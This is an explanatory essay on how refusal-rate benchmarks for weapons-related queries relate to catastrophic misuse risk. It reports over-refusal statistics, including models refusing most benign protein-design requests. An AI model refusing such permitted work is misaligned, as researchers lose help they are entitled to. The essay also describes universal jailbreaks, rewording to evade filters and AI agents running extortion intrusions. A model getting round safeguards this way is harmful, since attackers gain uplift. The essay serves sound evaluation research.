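# Refusal rates on weapons-related queries as evidence about catastrophic misuse risk

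## How refusals, capability and uplift relate to catastrophic misuse risk

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. To check the training, developers and outside testers send a model a fixed set of such requests and measure the refusal rate, which is the share that the model or its filters decline. This rate is easy to measure and understand, but even a rate of 99% doesn't by itself show how much safer the refusals make the world. That depends on who is asking, what the model could have told them, how far they would have got without it, and how much damage they would have done.

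### Refusals, safeguards, capability and uplift

A refusal is a single event, such as a chatbot replying that it cannot help when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, which include everything that limits misuse of the model once it is deployed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sketches how a developer might argue that its safeguards are sufficient. The hypothetical developer in the paper trains its model to refuse, screens inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report jailbreaks (inputs that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse). A model with a mediocre refusal rate can therefore have decent safeguards, for instance if the developer closes an account after a few suspicious questions.

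Capability is what a model could do without safeguards. A model that can work out why a virology experiment failed has a relevant capability, even if its safeguards prevent the public from using it.

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with the model than with only the tools they would otherwise use. If 5 of 100 students complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 12 of 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 7 percentage points. A very capable chatbot can still produce no uplift if the students could have found the same information online, or if they already had enough information.

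Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. If an equally good chatbot is free to download, a second one adds little, even though each gives the same 7-point uplift over a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this test to an earlier biosecurity study and finds that the study makes no comparison with information already on the Internet and doesn't mention defences such as controls on buying materials. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether an alarming answer improves anyone's chances of causing harm.

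### Who is asking

The same answer is worth different amounts to different people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sorts the actors behind biological threats by their training, facilities and money. His five classes fold into four:

| Actor type | Who belongs to it | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, with a basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
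| Trained individual | One to five people with relevant doctorates, perhaps with access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Expert group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates and a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| State programme | Larger teams with purpose-built or state-of-the-art facilities and plausible or likely state ties | $10 million to $10 billion |

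The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, falls in the third row.

Researchers define "novice" differently. Clymer and colleagues mean someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required participants in their biology trials to have passed at least one relevant college course, and excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. Righetti, by contrast, counts a biology graduate as a non-expert. An uplift figure for one of these populations therefore does not apply to another.

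Novices have the least expertise, so in principle they have the most to gain from AI. Righetti concentrates on lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. Trained individuals need less help, but they know what to ask and can often present a question as research, which it sometimes is. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes the users as scientists. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The research was dual-use, meaning it could serve legitimate or harmful ends, so the cases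 do not establish what the scientists intended.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate AI tools, and no longer in technical skill.

### Why biology, chemistry and cyber differ

A written protocol harms nobody until someone has obtained the materials, done the laboratory work and released the product. Several works treat this process as a chain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for example, describes a "biorisk chain" with different stages at which defenders can act. Some of those stages are well outside the AI company's control. The experts in a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) want screening of synthetic DNA orders as well as safeguards on the models.

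People disagree about how much protection the physical work gives, and much of the disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. If this skill matters a great deal, a novice with perfect instructions will still fail. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. The explosives case is weak evidence about virology, but it does count against the idea that difficult bench work always stops a determined person working alone.

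Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes how David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert, tested an unreleased chatbot for an unnamed company and found its answers about a pathogen attack chilling. An Anthropic executive responded that plausible-sounding text is different from what a person would need in order to act, and OpenAI argued that such expert tests do not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Both companies have an interest in that view. Still, Relman's account and theirs can both be true, since he was judging the chatbot's answers and they were talking about what a reader could do with them.

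Chemical weapons also require physical work, but their effects stay comparatively local. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment have weakened the material barriers that used to protect everyone by default.

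In cyber misuse, the model's output can be the attack itself. An AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses software tools to pursue a goal, can probe a network, break in and copy data while a person only supervises. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI executed or orchestrated the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion collective obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic chose notable cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse, but they show that attackers do not need a laboratory. Uplift should therefore track capability more closely in cyber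 than in biology, and one person can run many attempts at once.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures cyber harm in dollars, while Righetti counts deaths. A cyber catastrophe would require an attack on a vital target, such as a power grid or a banking system, or on a very large number of ordinary ones.

### A simple risk model

Four quantities, multiplied together for each actor type and then summed, give a rough measure of the risk a model adds:

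**Added risk = sum over actor types of n × g × u × H**

- n is the number of attempts that actors of this type make, say in a year.
- g is the chance that such an actor gets the help they need from the model.
- u is the rise in their chance of success if that help is unrestricted.
- H is the harm if an attempt succeeds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 100 attempts a year and get the help they need in a fifth of them (g = 0.2), which raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points (u = 0.001). Trained individuals make 2 attempts a year and get help in half of them, which raises their chance by 2 percentage points. A success kills 10,000 people in either case. Novices then add 100 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year, and trained individuals add 2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. If the developer improves its refusals so that g for novices drops to 0.02,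 but trained individuals get help as often as before, the total falls from 400 to 220. More than half the risk remains, even though novices get help only a tenth as often.

A refusal rate is at best a proxy for g. Reading a 99% refusal rate as g = 0.01 assumes that each actor needs only one answer and asks for it once. The true g could be lower for someone who needs thirty answers, and far higher for someone who rephrases until the model complies. The refusal rate doesn't measure the other three terms. For example, a model too weak to help anyone has a u of zero and adds no risk under this formula, even if it never refuses.

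Clymer and colleagues offer a finer version of g. They treat safeguards as a cost in time. For an attempt lasting time t, let p(t) be the probability of success and f(t) the distribution of how long actors are prepared to keep going. With a attempts a year and damage D per success, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift from the deployed model is R with the model minus R without it. (Their uplift is expected damage, where u is only a change in probability.) Safeguards enter by stretching the clock. If an actor would make r requests at a rate of Q a day, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) days, then

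p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q

An actor who makes 200 requests at 10 a day, and loses 30 days to refusals and bans, has the same chance of success on day 50 as an unrestricted model would have given on day 20. Whether the delay matters depends on the actor's patience. A refusal rate alone is not enough to determine E(r), but a red team, people the developer pays to try to defeat its safeguards, can measure it.

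Righetti's study makes a similar calculation, using estimates for lone actors who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He supposes that about 20% of roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus today, compared with 1% of 20 million science and engineering graduates. With a hypothetical AI that coaches both laboratory work and planning, the shares rise to 40% and 11%. This adds about 30,000 capable PhDs and 2 million capable graduates, before subtracting those whom the authorities or suppliers would stop. Graduates account for most of the increase, even though Righetti thinks a capable PhD is five times as likely to try.

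He estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and put the change at 0.1% to 0.6%. These estimates assume no further mitigations, so g is close to 1 in the notation above. They describe the risk that safeguards have to reduce, and the range is wide enough that quoting any single value could mislead.

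### What the formula leaves out

The four terms are not really independent. Righetti's estimate of the share of capable graduates who would try doubles when AI help is available, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, so a model that raises u can also raise n. Murray and colleagues likewise ask their experts to consider whether AI entices less sophisticated attackers. H can change as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to their methodology, models nine cyber scenarios and finds that AI adds risk in seven. The increase comes from more actors, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage, and none of these factors is the main one. AI also does not consistently favour weak attackers over strong ones. The results are tentative, but they suggest that holding H fixed understates cyber risk.

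The formula also treats help as all or nothing, though a partly useful answer may be enough for an expert and useless to a novice. It holds g constant, although a jailbreak posted online can quickly raise g for every actor type. It leaves out the model's benefits to defenders, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. An expected value can also give frequent small harms the same weight as a rare enormous one, though a government may reasonably fear the rare one more.

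### Which evidence bears on which term

Refusal tests provide evidence about g, and the evidence is better when testers try hard to get past the safeguards and record how much effort that took. Capability tests provide indirect evidence about u by showing what the model could contribute, ideally with refusals removed. A model that can't provide useful information cannot raise anyone's chances, but high scores don't establish that a model would. Gupta and colleagues found expert-level instruction in all four weapons domains they tested but material uplift in only one.

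Uplift studies come closest to measuring u, because they compare people who have the model with people who have only the usual tools. Anthropic ran its biological planning trials with the safeguards switched off, which in effect sets g to 1 and isolates u. But the participants only wrote plans, and nobody can ethically test whether an attack plan would work. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive indicators. They still base their own estimates on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), because studies with people are expensive and go out of date with each new model.

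Evidence about n and H has to come from outside the model. Account monitoring provides limited information about n. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. It is unknown how many were curious and how many meant harm, and the count misses anyone who used an unmonitored model. Estimates of H rest on past attacks, epidemics and accidents. Murray and colleagues judge reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and like Righetti they fill much of the gap with expert judgement.

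## How refusal rates on weapons queries are measured

To measure a refusal rate, a tester chooses a set of requests, sends them to a model under fixed conditions, collects one or more answers to each, decides which answers count as refusals, and calculates the average. There is no standard for any of these steps. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. Three biology benchmarks from the same summer show how much each choice can change the refusal rate.

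### Choosing the requests

A tester first has to decide what a model ought to refuse. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers approved each one by consensus. The should-refuse set has 398 prompts. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, and 149 concern dual-use research that a verified scientist might legitimately need. A model should always answer the remaining 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as the diplomacy of biological weapons treaties.

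The team tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (The paper reports these as "compliance" rates because it uses that word for the correct response to either set of prompts.) Eight Claude configurations exceeded 90%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. Rates for Google's models rose from about 9–12% in the Gemini 2.5 series to 45–54% in the next series. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1%. Results varied much less on the 144 harmless prompts, and most models answered more than 98% of them.

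The harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual, so a model could tell the two sets apart partly by style. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by writing each of 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differ only in the target protein. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses one from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. A typical task asks for a molecule that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin, depending on the version. Across the 141 prompts, the 19 models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) to 94.6% (Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI).

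Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept a legitimate research context in the dual-use prompts, since a molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. They therefore wrote another 15 prompts that state a harmful aim, ask for practical instructions and have no defensive purpose. They expected any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these. Eight models did, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused 1 of 75 attempts.

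The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of tasks. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models in the study refused 10.1% of requests to predict the protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Doubling the number of enzyme tasks would have made the same models look considerably stricter.

In both benchmarks, the subject of each request is plain from its wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests requests whose wording can mislead. Its 46 "red-team" tasks are fictional requests that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard in the attached data. In one, a user wants help producing a protein, and only the sequence file shows that the protein is a toxin. The 61 "routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. One is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin,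 which is the sort of work antivenom researchers do.

The team ran these tasks on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and use tools. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, which were based on published research, and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. The two rates were closely correlated (r = 0.91), which suggests that the wording of a request, rather than the underlying biology, triggered most refusals. If so, a high refusal rate on openly hazardous questions is poor evidence of how models respond to requests whose danger lies in an attached file.

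This may already be changing. LatchBio, whose staff co-wrote the benchmark, has since found that a newer version of xAI's Grok 4.6 has the best combined score on both kinds of task of any model it has tested, mainly because of the model's own judgement. LatchBio also has a stake in the subject. Its post *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a co-author from another company, American Wetware, who describes using AI for bioengineering as a daily frustration. The routine tasks also carry some risk, as the paper acknowledges, so some of those refusals may be defensible.

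*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examines small models from five architectures and finds that none cleanly separates benign from hazardous prompts. Their refusals often track whether something is legal rather than whether it is dangerous.

### The system prompt and the access route

Developers who build on a model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's request. Weidener and colleagues used a short one that told every model to act as a helpful computational biology assistant and answer fully. They then tried four alternatives on five models, using 36 of their test prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the alternatives but refused 86.7% under the fourth, which told it to decline whenever in doubt. Mistral Large 3's refusal rate rose from 0% to 35.6% under the same instruction. The two Claude models' rates changed by less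 than 7 percentage points overall. When the system prompt vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the harmless prompts, 61.7% compared with 41.7% under the original instructions.

One likely reason for Claude's stability is that many of its refusals don't come from the model. A developer's API, the interface through which other software reaches the model, can include a filter that blocks a request before the model processes it. On the 15 should-refuse prompts, every refusal from a Claude model was a block of this kind. After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere. They attribute this effect to the whole access route, including its filters. The uncertainty is large because the study included only four Anthropic models (the widest interval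 runs from about 6 to 78).

Wintermute and colleagues saw the same thing with other providers. Filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks the researchers gave GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%. The 4% figure does not show how often the model would have refused without the filters, because it could not refuse tasks they had already blocked.

A refusal rate measured through an API describes the service as it was on the date of the test. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after their first tests, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and a filter in the API produced none of its refusals in the first run but almost all of them in the second. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. A rate published at a model's launch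 may therefore be well out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

### Who is asking

The rate also depends on the user's account if the developer gives vetted users looser safeguards. Marshall and colleagues recommend this approach. Models would refuse the 249 catastrophe-related prompts for nearly everyone, but answer the 149 dual-use research prompts for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.

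If a developer implements this scheme perfectly, the model will refuse all 398 prompts (100%) from an ordinary account and 249 (63%) from a verified scientist. Both rates describe the same model working as intended. If the developer publishes only the first, readers will overestimate how much the safeguards restrict trained individuals, and if it publishes only the second, the safeguards will look lax.

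Vetting can also fail in ways that a refusal test won't reveal. Marshall and colleagues list shared credentials, forged identities, and the difficulty of verifying intent rather than identity. A test through a verified account would show what an impostor could obtain with access, but the chance of gaining access needs a separate estimate. Both affect g, the actor's chance of getting help.

### Collecting the answers

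Models produce their answers partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may accept the identical request the next time. Testers therefore send each prompt several times. Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt ten times, using the highest reasoning settings available to the public, and asked each question on its own without follow-ups or tools. Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times, and Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times.

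A tester can miss an occasional answer even after trying a prompt ten times. If a model answers a given prompt 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it will refuse all ten attempts and the tester will record a 100% refusal rate.

Results also depend on how the tester combines repeated attempts at the same prompt. Only 10 of the 398 BioTIER prompts were refused by every model at least seven times out of ten. When Marshall and colleagues required ten refusals out of ten, the number dropped to 4. The stricter rule is more relevant to misuse, since a person who wants an answer can ask again.

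### Judging the answers

A person, or more often another model, then grades the responses. For BioTIER, a block by the developer's filter counts as a refusal. Three small models from different companies judge everything else by majority vote, and reach consensus on about 96% of the answers they grade. They count a response as an answer if it provides the specific information the user requested, even if it is incomplete or full of warnings, and as a refusal if it gives only generic information. An empty response with no recoverable reasoning also counts as a refusal, although it could be due to a technical fault. Nobody checks whether the answers are correct, so a confident but useless reply counts the same as a competent one.

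RefusalBench grades responses on a five-step scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the model answers a different or narrower question), direct refusal, and no usable response. The paper defines strict refusal in two ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and unusable responses, while the main results count direct and indirect refusals. The second definition gives an overall refusal rate of 30.2%. Adding unusable responses makes it 31.5%, and adding partial compliance makes it 47.3%.

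Some models give mostly partial answers. On the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0%, complied fully with 16.2%, and complied partially with 64.3%. Its refusal rate is 17% if partial answers count as compliance and 81% if they count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues call this pattern "hedge-but-help" and found it in 9 of the 18 models they classed as frontier models. About a third of the partial answers in that group mentioned safety policy, biosecurity or dual-use concerns.

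"Partial compliance" covers everything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards something harmless. Adding a warning to an answer doesn't remove any information from it, and the study did not grade the content, so its results can't show whether these answers would help anyone cause harm.

Automated judges also make mistakes. When Weidener and colleagues tested different system prompts, they had to replace two of their three judges. One of the replacements labelled as unusable 58.1% of the responses it judged, although many were long technical answers. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt was 15.0% when the team excluded those responses, but would have been 93.3% if they had counted them as refusals. The team noticed the problem by reading some of the responses, which is a good reason to make this check routine.

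### One model, several refusal rates

The table compares refusal rates for six models that appear in both BioTIER and RefusalBench. Where Marshall and colleagues ran a model twice, the table shows both results for the hazardous prompts but only the first for the harmless ones. Approximate figures in the harmless column come from the ranges their paper reports for groups of models.

| Model | BioTIER, should refuse | RefusalBench, dual-use | RefusalBench, explicitly harmful | BioTIER, harmless | RefusalBench, benign |
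|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 100% | 100% | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2%, then 68.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 2–5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% | 87.7% | 100% | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% | 17.0% | 96.0% | about 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | below 30% | 95.3% | 100% | about 2% or less | 91.5% |

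The Claude models refuse most hazardous prompts in both BioTIER and RefusalBench, but almost no other result is consistent across the two benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 is among the more permissive models in BioTIER and the most restrictive in RefusalBench, where it refused nine in ten requests about ordinary human proteins. The difference in tasks or a filter on one of the access routes might explain this, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

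### Over-refusal and Youden's J

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set of hazardous prompts but is useless, so all three benchmarks include requests that measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests. A single such refusal can cause an automated research system that chains many steps together to fail entirely.

Youden's J, a statistic that comes from medical testing, combines the two kinds of error:

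**J = refusal rate on hazardous prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts**

Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 hazardous prompts and 90 of 100 benign ones. Its J, the hazardous refusal rate minus the benign one, is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Model B refuses 80 of the hazardous prompts and 5 of the benign ones, so its J is 0.75. Over all 200 prompts, A refuses 92.5% and B refuses 42.5%, but A refuses benign prompts almost as often as hazardous ones. J is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses every hazardous prompt and no benign ones.

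Weidener and colleagues argue on this basis that the raw refusal rate misranks models. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate in their study but a J of only 0.038. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall refusal rate, at 46.3%, and first by J, at 0.787. Among three successive versions of Claude Opus, 4.5 and 4.6 both have a J of about 0.67, and 4.7 drops to 0.234. All three refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign ones, up from about a third. Its overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9% only because it refused more legitimate and borderline requests, so the increase does not show that it became safer.

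The argument is sound, but it depends on which prompts count as hazardous. J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though many of those prompts are requests that a working scientist could reasonably make. Helping to design a molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, counts as a failure. Weidener and colleagues also calculate J with their 15 explicitly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 stays first, at 0.970, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. The researchers warn that a single J value means little unless the reader knows which prompts it was calculated with.

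J also gives both errors equal weight, which is hard to defend when the subject is catastrophe. If answering a hazardous request counts w times as much as refusing a benign one, and the two kinds of request are equally common, the dual-use figures give Grok 4.20 a penalty of 18.3w + 3.0 per hundred requests of each kind and Opus 4.7 a penalty of 76.6. Grok is better only if w is below about 4. In real use, benign requests vastly outnumber hazardous ones. If one request in 10,000 were hazardous, the threshold for w would be about 40,000. Even that weight may be reasonable if the hazardous answer could contribute to an epidemic and the benign refusal delays a researcher by ten minutes.

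All five RefusalBench authors work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they wrote the paper for people choosing a model to run automated protein design. Refusals are mostly an obstacle for these readers, and J suits them quite well. It is also a useful check on developers who advertise high refusal rates. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse should look at the two rates separately.

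### Chemical and cyber requests

Biology has the most detailed recent refusal tests. For chemical weapons, the main options are broader benchmarks such as *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). As Marshall and colleagues describe it, *FORTRESS* pairs adversarial prompts with benign counterparts and scores models on both risk and over-refusal. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, political violence, and other crimes. Adversarial prompts are designed to get around a model's safeguards, so scores on them aren't comparable with BioTIER's, which come from direct questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes plans to extend that benchmark to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics.

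An older test on controlled substances found a similar gap between developers. According to Weidener and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the test's prompts, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. Both models are now obsolete, and controlled substances are very different from chemical weapons, but the result suggests that large differences between providers are not new or limited to biology.

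Attackers and defenders make many of the same requests, which is a problem for cyber tests. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may ask for the same help as a criminal. *CyberSecEval*, a series of benchmarks from Meta, tests whether models will help with cyberattacks. Its second edition (2024) added harmless requests that sound malicious, to measure over-refusal. *AgentHarm*, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a model tools and a harmful task with several steps. Some of the tasks involve cybercrime. It records whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, how much of the task it completes. The models tested in the original *AgentHarm* and *FORTRESS* papers and the early editions of *CyberSecEval* are all more than a year old, so those scores don't show how often current systems refuse.

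Measuring task completion makes sense for agents, because one task may require dozens of decisions. If a model had a 10% chance of refusing at each of ten steps, and one refusal ended the task, it would finish only 35% of the time. A refusal rate per request would then make the safeguards look weaker than they are. It would make them look stronger than they are if the user can reword the refused step and carry on, or do that step by hand. An agent may also have done the harmful part of a task before it refuses a later step.

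### Averages and sampling error

The tester then averages the results into one number, which can hide a weakness in a particular subject. The four models with the highest refusal rates in BioTIER, all of them Claude models, shared a weakness in a single theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't identify for safety reasons. That theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts these models answered, and they answered up to 83% of the prompts in it. Most of the 52 models answered all of them. A model with a 96% refusal rate would therefore still have answered many of a person's questions about that subject.

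A perfect score would not rule out such a hole either. Imagine that a model refuses all 398 hazardous prompts. If its true answer rate on prompts of this kind were 0.75%, the chance of seeing 398 refusals in a row would be

0.9925³⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05

The result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any answer rate up to about 0.75%, or 7 to 8 answers for every 1,000 similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

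Repeated attempts at one prompt reveal little about how a model would respond to others, so sending 398 prompts ten times each is not equivalent to sending 3,980 different prompts. Published confidence intervals are sometimes calculated as if it were. Each Claude model in RefusalBench refused the 15 explicitly harmful prompts in all 75 attempts, for which Weidener and colleagues give an interval of 95.1% to 100%. Applying the same formula to the 15 prompts instead of the 75 attempts gives a lower limit of about 80%.

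The limits are even wider for individual themes. The 398 BioTIER prompts cover 29 themes, and the smallest themes have five prompts each. A model that refuses all five could still have a true answer rate of up to 45% on that theme.

All of these calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, but they are not. Specialists wrote them in English to cover a list of topics, as single questions with no jailbreak attempts. The 0.75% limit therefore applies only to prompts the same people might have written in the same way, not to requests from someone who changes their approach after a refusal.

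## What repeated attempts and jailbreaks do to a refusal rate

Benchmarks send each request a fixed number of times, but a person who wants an answer can send it again, reword it, spend an afternoon looking for a jailbreak, or copy one from a forum. A published answer rate is therefore a poor estimate of g, the person's chance of getting the help they need.

### Asking again

Suppose a model answers a particular hazardous request with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the last, like another roll of a die. The model refuses one attempt with probability 1 − p, and refuses k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of getting at least one answer is therefore

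**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

At a refusal rate of 95%, p is 0.05. (One answer in twenty is also the limit that xAI uses as a safety criterion.) After 14 attempts the chance of an answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, and after 45 attempts it is about 90%. Higher refusal rates push these numbers up quickly:

| Refusal rate | Average attempts per answer | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
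| 95% | 20 | 14 | 45 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 |

Raising the refusal rate from 95% to 99.9% means that getting an answer takes fifty times as many attempts on average, though the improvement looks small. Most people would tire of typing two thousand attempts by hand, but a simple script could send them with little effort unless the developer noticed the traffic and closed the account.

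A dangerous project usually needs more than one answer. If someone makes up to 45 attempts at each of 20 questions, their chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.90²⁰, or about 12%, and it could take up to 900 requests. This is strong protection against someone who gives up on a question after 45 refusals, but much weaker protection against someone more patient. With up to 103 attempts per question, the chance of getting all 20 rises to 90%, and someone who never gives up needs about 400 requests on average. Refusals slow that person down and expose them to detection, but they don't stop the project.

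This assumes that the model is equally likely to answer every request. If a model instead always answers 5% of hazardous requests and never answers the rest, its average answer rate is also 5%, but repeating a refused request 45 times achieves nothing, and a person who needs 20 particular answers will almost certainly miss some. Real models fall somewhere in between. The weak theme that Marshall and colleagues found in the Claude models is closer to the second case. Testers can show which case a model is closer to by publishing results for each prompt or theme, because an overall average hides the difference.

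### One jailbreak for every question

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on nearly all requests in a restricted domain. Testers use different thresholds for "nearly all". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

Even with that fairly loose standard, if each request succeeds 75% of the time and the person makes up to four attempts at each of 20 questions, their chance of getting every answer is about 92%, compared with 12% in the earlier example. They need about 27 requests on average. If the jailbreak always fails on the same quarter of the questions, the person will be missing about five answers and will have to get them another way.

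The independence assumption fails here because all 20 answers depend on whether the person has found the jailbreak. Suppose 100 people each ask the same 20 questions once. Five have a universal jailbreak and get every answer, while the other 95 get none. The answer rate across all 2,000 requests is 5%, and five people have a complete set. If each request had an independent 5% chance of being answered, the overall rate would be about the same, but the chance that anyone got all 20 answers would be practically zero.

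A universal jailbreak also changes when an attacker has to spend time. Clymer and colleagues model safeguards by the time they add to an attacker's work, and let that time depend on the number of requests. An attacker who retries each question spends extra time on every answer, while one with a universal jailbreak spends most of it at the start, and anyone they share the jailbreak with spends almost none. The number of requests a project needs then offers little protection, and safety depends mainly on how hard the jailbreak is to find.

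### What it costs to find one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In one pair of tests, its experts attacked the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The first attack took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks led to similarly high rates of compliance, so a refusal rate measured after the jailbreak would not have distinguished the two models, even though the second took about 40 times as long to break.

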